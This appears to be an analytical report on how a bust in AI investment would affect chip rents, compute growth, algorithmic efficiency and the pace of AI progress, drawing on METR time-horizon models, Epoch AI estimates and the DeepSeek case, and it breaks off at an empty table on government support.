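Customers won't pay much for an obsolete chip, so rents are a better test. In December 2025, Princeton CITP thought that rental prices, as far as they could be determined, did not support the industry's claims of strong demand for old chips. But from January to October 2026, rents rose 160 percent for the H200, an improved H100, and 35 percent for the H100, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The rent for the six-year-old A100 also rose over that period.

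Ornn, which sells data on computing prices and supplied those figures, studied the A100 more closely. Between March and September 2026, the A100's spot rent, the price without a long contract, rose 20 percent. The share of available capacity that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 percent, even though available capacity grew.

One possible reason is the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on whatever chips are cheapest. Ornn calculated that output from one such model cost 12 cents per million tokens (word fragments) on a fully used A100, compared with 27 cents on an H100. The measurements used different software set-ups, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller. Ornn also estimated that a five-year contract for an A100 should cost about 80 percent as much per hour as a one-month contract, compared with 60 percent for an H100. The A100 design would be more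 than 11 years old when such a contract ended.

These rents make it very hard to believe that chips last only one to three years. But customers are paying them during a shortage, when those who can't get a new chip will take an old one, so the rents are weaker evidence of what an A100 would earn if demand collapsed. Andreessen Horowitz and Ornn also have an interest in a busy market for computing power.

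Rents peaked in the autumn and then began to fall. The rent for the B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, peaked in mid-October, and those for the H200 and B200 peaked in November. Ornn's indexes, as reported by SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, show these changes up to about 23 November:

| Chip | Rent per hour | Fall from autumn peak |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | $6.53 | 16 percent |
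| B200 (newer) | $9.07 | 8.8 percent |
| B300 (newer still) | $10.87 | 24 percent |

After a rise of 160 percent, a fall of 16 percent still leaves the H200 at more than twice its January rent.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 25 November that SpaceX had cut its spot price for small groups of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12 (IT之家, *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力*, 2026). SemiAnalysis also said that Anthropic might not renew its contract for about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was already offering capacity for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that Anthropic was very likely to keep renting and wanted much more.

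CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that another firm, New Street Research, thought SpaceX had only brought small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google already paid, and did not consider the cut a collapse. Even on that view, small customers no longer had to pay a premium for scarce chips. An H200 rented out at even $5 an hour earns many times the cost of its electricity, so its owner would have no reason to switch it off.

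### How chip lifetimes change the effect of a bust

The dispute over lifetimes matters a great deal for the delay between a cut in spending and a fall in computing power. The table repeats the earlier example for chips that last three, five and eight years. It assumes that additions had been doubling every year before the period in the example too:

| Years after the cut begins | Stock, three-year life | Stock, five-year life | Stock, eight-year life |
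|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 16 | 19 | 19.9 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 | 21.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 23.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 25 |

If chips last three years, the stock is shrinking by the second year and has fallen to half its peak by the third, whereas if they last eight years, it is still growing in the fourth. Evidence from older chips supports the two longer lifetimes, at least for serving customers and running experiments.

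A bust could also keep chips in use longer. Owners often retire a working chip because a new one would do more with the same electricity and space. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's power capacity per H100-equivalent fell from about 1.9 kilowatts at the end of 2023 to 1.1 at the end of 2025. If companies could no longer afford so many new chips, they would have more reason to repair the old ones and keep them running. But where electricity was the scarcest resource, a company with cash would still gain from replacing them.

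## How much progress depends on ever more computing power

In a bust, developers would probably keep most of their computers but add new ones more slowly. The effect on AI progress depends on how much past improvement came from growth in computing power and how much from better methods. Both have advanced quickly for years, so their effects are hard to separate.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

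Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's errors to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. More computation reduces errors, but with diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase removes a tenth of the avoidable errors, a model that makes 100 such errors with 1 unit of computation will make 90 with 10 units and 81 with 100 units. Steady improvement therefore requires computation to keep multiplying.

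Researchers also find methods that reach the same result with less computation, which raises algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical computation × algorithmic efficiency

Tom Davidson used this measure in a report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, to estimate how far developers were from building AI that could do all cognitive work.

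If physical computation grows by a factor of 5 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 15. If a bust cuts physical growth to a factor of 1.5 and efficiency gains continue unchanged, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.5. Progress seems to follow the number of doublings, so a logarithmic scale is more appropriate for measuring the slowdown. Effective compute would double 2.2 times a year instead of 3.9, so progress would continue at about 55 percent of its former pace, even though the annual growth factor would fall by 70 percent.

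Fivefold growth roughly matches the recent trend in frontier training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. The figure for efficiency is much less certain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The same cut in the growth of physical computing power would leave progress at 47 percent of its former pace if efficiency growth is at the low end of that range, and at 77 percent if it is at the high end.

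The formula can mislead if computing power falls suddenly, because a better method improves only the training done after its discovery. If efficiency triples each year, a developer that lost nine tenths of its computers would need about two years before it could train a new model as good as its last one, though it could keep improving the old model in the meantime. But a sudden loss on that scale is much less likely than slower growth in computing power.

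### A model in which progress keeps pace with compute

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, which it calls their time horizon. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months. Computing power also grew exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, asked what would happen to time horizons if that growth slowed.

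They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective training compute. They also assume that efficiency improves through experiments, which need computers, and that new ideas may become harder to find as methods get better. They take the equation for this from the economics of innovation:

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the computation used for experiments. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means ideas become harder to find at a faster rate.

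Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experiments grow at a steady rate, efficiency settles at the growth rate that keeps this fraction constant. Any faster, and ideas would get harder to find more quickly than experiments increased, which would pull the growth rate back down. After a transition that takes months at recent growth rates:

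growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Training and experiments both draw on a developer's research computers. If each takes a constant share of them, both grow at the same rate as research computing overall, which gives the main result:

growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research computing

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training computation rises by 1 percent. Time horizons and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so under these assumptions s must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. (All these growth rates are logarithmic.)

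By this estimate, AI progress would fall to about 25 percent of its former pace, compared with 55 percent in the simple calculation of effective compute. That calculation assumed that efficiency would keep tripling every year after the bust. Here, efficiency would grow only about 1.3-fold a year, because researchers would have fewer computers for experiments than they had expected.

The assumption that only experiments matter changes the result only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model and kept their number growing at OpenAI's rate of 1.6 times a year, halving the growth of computing power still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent. A bust would probably slow hiring as well, which would bring the figure closer to 50 percent.

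### How well the evidence supports it

To test whether s is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with nearly the same methods but very different amounts of computation. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against training computation on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope.

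A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within each group of results. Gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta gave its large and small Llama models the same training data, which uses extra computation inefficiently. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95 percent. The comparison covers about a 10,000-fold range of computation but only two model families. The Qwen models' time horizons were inferred from other tests, and METR measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than usual.

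The test also can't show that computing power caused the progress. Any two quantities that grow at steady rates will appear proportional to each other, so progress would also appear proportional to anything else that grew steadily over the same years, such as spending on training data. The claim that slower growth in computing power would slow progress rests on the model's assumptions.

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, as reported by The Information. These imply that its computing power would grow at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The delays are relative to a future in which growth never slows:

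| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50 percent success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50 percent success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80 percent success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50 percent success, if returns to computation diminish | 7 years |

The harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after growth has slowed. If the doubling time goes from seven months to 14, a milestone two doublings away is delayed by 14 months and one six doublings away by three and a half years.

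When OpenAI made these projections, it planned to spend more every year, so the delays come only from slower growth in spending. Its plans have since changed, and the projected dates are outdated. But if the model is right, a cut in spending would cause longer delays than these.

The model explicitly excludes a software-only singularity, which its critics consider the most important possibility. In such a singularity, AI systems would improve AI methods faster and faster without more computers. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one of the strongest objections to this possibility is that better methods require experiments, which require computers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this objection is correct and accept that their forecast would hold only until such a singularity began.

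Computing power might not be the only limit on automated research. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report which argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by work they can't do in parallel. That limit would slow progress with or without a bust, so a shortage of computing power would matter somewhat less.

### Slower growth even without a bust

The growth of computing power may slow even without a market bust. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that projects take longer as they get bigger. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes one to three years, and building an advanced chip factory takes four to five. Every tenfold increase in a developer's computing power therefore adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the resulting model.

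Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion and see whether it makes money before deciding on the next, and each decision takes longer than the one before. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment at the time, and the total was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the slower decisions to delay this until around 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of the computers.

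A commenter on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* makes a similar forecast without assuming a bust. If the trend from 2022 to 2026 continued, training systems would draw 5 gigawatts in 2028, but the commenter expects them to draw only 2 gigawatts by then and to reach 5 gigawatts around 2030.

Forecasts of a slowdown in computing growth have been wrong before. In the early 2020s CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the cost of training and the limited supply of chips meant computing power could not keep growing for long, and that a slowdown might already have begun. Developers then spent far more than before. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concluded that growth could continue until 2030, but listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

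If growth was going to slow anyway, a bust would cause less of the eventual slowdown. Suppose efficiency triples each year and a bust cuts the growth of physical computation to 1.5 times a year. Progress would then run at 68 percent of its no-bust pace if physical computation would otherwise have grown 3 times a year, compared with 55 percent if it would have grown 5 times.

*AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, allows for such a slowdown. It treats training computation, experiments and human researchers as separate inputs. In the simulation, AI systems gradually take over coding and then the choice of research directions. Limits on chips, investment, energy or recruitment can slow the growth of any of the inputs.

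The group's median forecast for a "superhuman coder" is about five years later than in its previous model. Slower projected growth in the leading developer's computing power and workforce accounts for about one year of the difference. Including experiments, which the previous model had left out, added another year. The rest came mostly from changes in how much AI was expected to speed up AI research.

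In most of the group's simulations, better software contributes more than half of the progress towards human-level AI, so a shortage of computers would slow progress but not stop it. In 38 percent of the simulations, once AI has fully automated AI research, improvements in its judgement about which experiments to run are enough to make progress accelerate without more computers. In the median simulation, these improvements are not enough, and each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last if nothing else improved.

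Many of the model's settings are guesses, as the AI Futures Project admits. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, found that assuming a steady exponential trend in time horizons, instead of an accelerating one, moved his date for fully automated coding from about 2029 to 2034. That assumption therefore mattered more than the revisions to computing power, although those revisions were much milder than a bust would be.

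### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Time horizons have grown faster since 2024. In December 2025, Kokotajlo put the recent doubling time at about four months, compared with seven over the longer period. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project again put it at a little over four months, and Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By May, METR's tests were becoming too easy. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level.

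This acceleration is a problem for the derivation by Whitfill and colleagues, which assumes time horizons grow at a constant rate. If computing power kept growing at the old rate while the doubling time fell from seven months to four, something other than total computing power must have changed, because each unit of growth in computing power was producing about 75 percent more progress than before.

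Kokotajlo thinks the most likely explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers began using much more computation for it in 2024. At first this added little to the total computation used for training, because reinforcement learning was a small part of that total.

For example, suppose a developer uses 99 units of computation for ordinary training and 1 for reinforcement learning. It then increases reinforcement learning tenfold three times:

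| Reinforcement learning | Total training computation | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 10 | 109 | 9 percent |
| 100 | 199 | 83 percent |
| 1,000 | 1,099 | 452 percent |

A developer could have paid for the first increase during a bust, but the last increase requires more than five times as much computation as before. Reinforcement learning therefore made progress less dependent on funding while it was a small part of training, but makes progress more dependent on funding once it takes up most of training. For this reason, Kokotajlo expected growth in time horizons to slow towards its long-run average, though the figures for early 2026 showed no sign of a slowdown.

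That slowdown would only mean that developers had used up an unusually easy source of improvement. But if it arrives during a bust, many people will probably blame the bust, and they might also conclude that AI has reached its limits.

Letting models reason for longer before they answer makes the best results less sensitive to a bust. Having a model work 100 times longer on one hard problem takes few extra computers, so a developer could keep announcing impressive results even if its stock of computers stopped growing.

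Wider use of AI is more sensitive to the supply of computing power. If each customer's question takes ten times as much computation, the same computers can answer only a tenth as many questions. In a funding drought, developers would have to ration long reasoning or charge more for it, which would widen the gap between what the best models can do and what most people can afford to use. In a demand failure, idle computers would make long reasoning cheaper.

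AI research is one of the heaviest uses of long reasoning. A developer that relies on AI agents to write code and run experiments needs computers for the agents as well as for the experiments. Because agents, unlike human researchers, can't keep thinking when computers are scarce, a shortage reduces the amount of research more directly as AI does more of it.

### The dispute over timelines

In late 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, the writer who later analysed Anthropic's prospectus, said he expected a financial crisis to have "at most modest effects" on forecasts of when AI will become dangerous enough to threaten humanity's existence.

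A reader objected that current timelines seem to depend on developers raising huge sums for data centres and for paying highly skilled people to produce training data. The reader thought a crisis might make investors more cautious than the economics justified, because they would be anxious to look responsible. Whitfill and colleagues leave spending on training data out of their model, but a developer that had secured its computers years in advance might still have to stop hiring the experts who write tasks for its models.

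Another reader suspected that the bubble would burst only after the doubling time of time horizons had returned to seven months. But AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, even though the last estimates from the spring put the doubling time at close to four months.

Part of the disagreement is about whether a crisis would reduce spending on computers at all. Todd, for instance, expects a large slowdown only if investment falls and stays down. Even people who agree about spending can disagree about whether efficiency would keep improving. The table shows how far a two-year slowdown would set progress back if computing power had been growing 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, and computing power then returned to its old growth rate:

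| Growth of computing power during the two years | Delay if efficiency keeps its pace | Delay if efficiency slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times a year | 6 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 times a year | 11 months | 18 months |
| None | 14 months | 24 months |

The middle row reasonably approximates a funding drought in which companies' spending stays flat. In the earlier example of a stock of 15.5 units, adding another 8 units instead of 16 would still increase the stock by about half in the first year. The right-hand column probably exaggerates the delay, because efficiency gains would take some months to slow down.

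None of these delays is longer than the slowdown itself. Whitfill and colleagues forecast delays of four to seven years because growth in their scenario never returns to its old rate. Someone who expects investors to return within two years can therefore accept their model and still agree with Mowshowitz that the effect would be modest.

The distance to dangerous AI matters just as much. Suppose a bust has no effect for two years, because computers already on order keep arriving, and then permanently halves the pace of progress. A system that was otherwise three years away would arrive one year late, and one that was ten years away would arrive eight years late.

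Recent trends suggest that some important capabilities could arrive before a bust had much effect. In spring 2026, the longest tasks METR could still measure were 16 hours long. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly three and a half doublings longer. At four months per doubling, models would complete half of month-long tasks by mid-2027. Because computers take time to arrive after they are ordered, a funding shortage that began in 2027 might not reduce the supply of new ones until mid-2028, which is also Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding.

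## Whether better methods could make up for scarce computers

Developers who can't get many more computers could try to make up for it by improving their methods faster. In the earlier example, physical computation grew 5 times a year and efficiency 3 times, so effective compute grew 15 times. If physical growth fell to 1.5 times a year, efficiency would have to grow 10 times a year to keep up the old pace:

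| Growth of efficiency | Growth of effective compute | Approximate pace, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times a year | 1.95 times a year | 25 percent |
| 3 times a year | 4.5 times a year | 55 percent |
| 6 times a year | 9 times a year | 80 percent |
| 10 times a year | 15 times a year | 100 percent |

The lowest figure assumes, as the time-horizon model does, that researchers find fewer improvements when they get fewer new computers for experiments. Any figure above 3 assumes that a shortage of computers makes researchers more inventive.

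### How researchers measure efficiency

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency had grown about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. They counted only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated growth of about sixfold a year.

Ho and colleagues first gave 179 models a common ability score based on 38 standard tests, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in one family share the same methods and data but differ in training computation, so the differences in their scores show what computation achieves by itself. On average, multiplying computation by e (about 2.7) raised the score by 0.168 points. The best models' scores were also rising by 0.297 points a year more than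 extra computation could explain, which gives:

yearly growth in efficiency = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on the model family used. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The Llama 3.1 estimate is higher because extra computation helped those models less, so more of the improvement is attributed to better methods. The full range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year.

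The same calculation suggests that the best models would have gained about 0.3 points a year with no growth in training computation, compared with the 0.55 they actually gained. Better methods could therefore sustain a little over half the pace of progress, though the uncertainty range runs from a fifth to nine tenths. This assumes that researchers would have found the same methods without more computers for their experiments.

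Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains counted as better methods in these estimates may have come from better training data instead of new algorithms. If so, cutting the budget for expert-written data could slow those gains even where chips were plentiful.

### Old abilities and new ones

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers can match what another model has already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of ability, it includes only the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them. Between 2023 and 2025, the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level, and by about 60 a year in a subjectively weighted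 average. The author expected a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 2 to 200.

A commenter on the full post thought this was too high. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests, and more test questions leak into the training data over time. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before they answer. A model that matches an old score by reasoning longer has shifted some computation from training to use, so the reduction in training computation overstates the total reduction.

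Suppose a developer needs 100 units of computation to train the first model that can do some task, and a year later a rival needs only 5. Catch-up efficiency has risen twentyfold. But 100 units may not now achieve what 2,000 would have achieved a year earlier, because the rival knew the task was possible and may have trained its model on answers from the first one, a technique called distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation because the computation for the final training run doesn't include the computation that went into those answers.

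In a bust, fast catch-up would let small developers match the best models of 2026 cheaply, but it would do much less to produce abilities that no model has yet.

### Whether scarcity makes researchers thriftier

In a New York Times article reprinted in DT Next's *Course correction*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that people invent ways to use less of whatever is expensive, which economists call directed technical change. High oil prices in the 1970s led to more efficient engines. After the Mississippi flood of 1927 drove many farm workers away, landlords in flooded counties bought tractors sooner than those in unaffected counties. Frey expects AI companies with less money to build models that need fewer chips and less power. Low (2025) introduces the same article in *Why A Bursting Bubble Would Make AI More Effective, Productive* with the blunter claim that easy money has made developers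 wasteful and even lazy.

These examples show that scarcity changes what people invent, but not that they invent more in total. The landlords also had money to spend on tractors, whereas a developer may be short of everything when funding is scarce.

AI companies already had a strong reason to economise during the boom. Cutting computing costs by 10 percent in the first half of 2026 would have saved Anthropic almost $900 million. But a developer in a race may prefer an expensive method that works now to a cheaper one that takes six months to perfect, and a bust could change that preference. In a demand failure, however, idle chips would be cheap to rent, so developers would have less reason to use fewer of them.

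Frey also says that the collapse of the AI industry in the 1980s pushed researchers away from hand-written rules and towards systems that learn from examples. That example gives less reason to expect quick results, because neural networks, the learning systems behind today's models, did not dominate the field until after 2012, when researchers had far more data and much faster chips.

### DeepSeek and the export controls

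DeepSeek is the usual modern example of making do with fewer computers. Frey cites it, and so does The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet*, which describes a possible "good bust" in which companies learn to manage with fewer Nvidia chips.

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The United States barred sales of the H800 to China a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Training took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days, according to its technical report. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar ability released five months earlier.

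Most of this elevenfold saving came from a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each word fragment. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion for each fragment. Meta's model uses all 405 billion of its parameters. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion fragments, so training V3 took roughly one eleventh of the calculations.

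DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with less precise 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process faster. To cope with the H800's slow connections, its engineers arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit.

Meta's choice supports Frey's argument, because the company had plenty of chips and chose the simpler design to keep training stable. But Google had published work on mixture-of-experts models years earlier, when it had no shortage of chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 17 innovations behind V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed only five. Even that may overstate its share, since companies tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek's efficiency therefore relied heavily on methods that other researchers had already found, some at companies with far more computers.

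The saving may also have been fairly ordinary. Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the existing fall in training costs, given that it was weaker than the best American models. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls, so he had reasons to play down the saving. But comparing V3 with Llama alone probably does exaggerate it, because Meta had chosen an unusually expensive design.

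DeepSeek also had more chips than its reputation suggests. Its parent, High-Flyer, had about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, though nobody has confirmed that figure. The famous $5.6 million cost of V3 covers only the final training, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, not the earlier research and experiments.

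Later Chinese models have continued to improve without much more computation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, took about as many calculations to train as DeepSeek's V3 but scored higher on many tests. One reason was a different way of adjusting the parameters during training, which had roughly halved the computation needed in Moonshot's earlier experiments. DeepSeek's V3.2 reduced the computation needed to process long documents by having the model consult only selected parts of the text at each step.

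In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to a lack of training computation and said it planned to use more. Three years after the export controls began, a company known for its efficiency did not expect better methods alone to make up for the shortage.

### What past discoveries cost

Finding a better method usually takes far fewer computers than training a frontier model. Barnett estimated how much computing went into the papers that introduced 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have made about half of these discoveries with no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter required almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed only brief tests. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in countries such as China.

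The computation used for the other discoveries was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so a typical project would occupy less than a thousandth of its computers. On this evidence, even a severe bust would leave the largest developers with plenty of computing power to find new methods.

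Discovering better methods takes more computing than Barnett counts, though. He includes only the successful experiments that researchers published, but a developer can't know in advance which ideas will succeed. He also leaves out much of the later work needed to check that a method still helps in a large model. In 2024, about two thirds of OpenAI's computing spending went to research other than final training runs, which suggests that the computing he leaves out is substantial.

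Some discoveries also help only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient. Including estimates for methods they had not tested, the total was still less than 100 times.

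Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. The larger was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 puts the advantage of an early form of the Transformer at about 350 times.

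The other change came from DeepMind researchers, who discovered in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data. Correcting this gave a further 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. With smaller improvements included, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, and innovations that depend on scale account for 88 percent of it, measured logarithmically.

Much of the apparently steady improvement in methods may therefore have come from the same few methods giving larger gains as computing power grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at a fixed, very small scale, the total gain since 2012 was only about 20 times, or about 1.3 times a year. That matches the lowest figure in the table at the start of this section.

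The match is a coincidence, and the evidence has serious limits. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rely on a very long extrapolation. The study also covers only the period before developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Frontier developers would still have their enormous computers after a bust, so they would keep the Transformer's present advantage. They would lose only the further gains from even larger training runs.

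The Transformer is also an example of a method that took little computation to discover but needs a great deal to reach its full value. Its inventors ran all their experiments on machines with eight 2016 chips. By contrast, the DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models to work out the right balance between model size and data.

During a bust, researchers could invent something as important as the Transformer but might not recognise its importance. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that some methods give little benefit, or even make models worse, until developers use them on a large enough scale. A developer with no money for larger runs might abandon such a method after a disappointing small test.

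### Whether researchers can stand in for computers

A developer that keeps its staff but gets no new computers could ask its researchers to plan experiments more carefully. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computers. This is the percentage by which a company increases its computers per researcher when computers become 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers. An elasticity of zero means the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. The higher the elasticity, the more easily one can replace the other.

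For example, suppose researchers and computers contribute equally to a developer's research, and the developer loses half its computers. If the elasticity is zero, its research output halves, and hiring more researchers won't help. If the elasticity is 2.58, output falls by only about 27 percent, and the developer can restore it by hiring about 62 percent more researchers.

The figure of 2.58 comes from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which covers OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, these companies greatly increased their computing per researcher. This suggests that computing and researchers can replace each other fairly easily.

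But perhaps the companies bought more computers because useful experiments had become larger. If frontier models grow tenfold, an experiment close to frontier scale takes ten times as much computation. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to about zero.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies, and the figures for pay and chips include much guesswork. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computation used for training. This implies that every company could run the same number of frontier-scale experiments every year, so the data can hardly show whether companies replaced experiments with researchers.

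A pause in computing growth does less harm to research in the version of the model where experiments must grow along with frontier models. Suppose a developer has 300 units of computing for experiments and its largest training run takes 100. It can run three experiments at full scale, and that number stays the same whether both amounts grow tenfold or both stop growing. Researchers would therefore lose little from a freeze, provided that the developer didn't move their computers to something else.

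A developer under pressure might well do that. In the earlier example, the developer that quadrupled the size of its final runs could run only one and a half full-scale experiments (30 units ÷ 20), down from nine (45 ÷ 5). Training a larger model now would therefore slow later improvement in methods.

If instead the total amount of computing matters, a freeze would end the yearly increase that researchers had been getting. The pessimistic figure of 1.3 times a year is based on this assumption. But if the elasticity is also as high as 2.58, extra researchers could make up for much of the loss, and efficiency would grow faster than 1.3 times a year for as long as the developer could pay them.

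### Whether AI systems could do the research

A developer short of money for staff might use AI systems as researchers instead, but those systems also run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour as a possible bottleneck, along with the computing needed for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. If funding became scarce, a developer could be short of all of these.

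*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, which is close to the situation in a long bust. In the model, this requires AI systems to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that the work only people can do doesn't hold everything back. Each chip must also support more and more automated research, or the developer will only spread the same computing over more tasks.

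Suppose 1,000 chips do the work of 1,000 human researchers. If better methods double their efficiency, the same chips do the work of 2,000. Progress then accelerates only if the next doubling takes less than twice as much research in total. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of total research has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the 2 needed for acceleration.

When Tadepalli varied his assumptions within the range of published evidence, research kept accelerating in 49 percent of simulations. He warns that the data are too poor to treat that figure as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter of the two limits in 80 percent of the simulations. Research kept accelerating in 85 percent of the simulations in the top fifth for efficiency growth, but in none of those in the bottom fifth.

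Tadepalli's model leaves out the computers needed for experiments and training, which matter most in a bust. He measures past research effort by the number of staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If staff and computing power for experiments contributed equally to research, and computing power for experiments grew as fast as OpenAI's total, each doubling of research effort would have made AI only about 1.8 times as efficient. That is below the threshold for progress to accelerate, so it would slow down.

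Automated research could still grow considerably during a bust, even if its growth didn't accelerate forever. Tadepalli's central estimate is that the work AI systems can do per chip grows about 2.5 times a year. If that continued through a two-year bust, the same chips could do about six times as much automated research by the end. But the additional AI researchers would have to share roughly the same computers for their experiments. They might make up for running fewer experiments by choosing better ones. Whether they could depends on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure, using data from years when humans did nearly all the research.

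## Whether governments would replace private money

If investors stopped funding an AI developer, it might turn to a government. The government could rescue the company by buying its shares or paying its debts. It could also buy AI services, build its own computers, or guarantee loans, repaying lenders if the borrower defaults.

The cost depends on what the government wants to save. At its third-quarter costs and November revenue, OpenAI would need about $44 billion a year. The five hyperscalers and CoreWeave would need up to $360 billion of outside money or savings to carry out their plans for 2027. The table compares the larger sum with American examples of each kind of support:

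| Kind of support | Example | Amount | Share of $360 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
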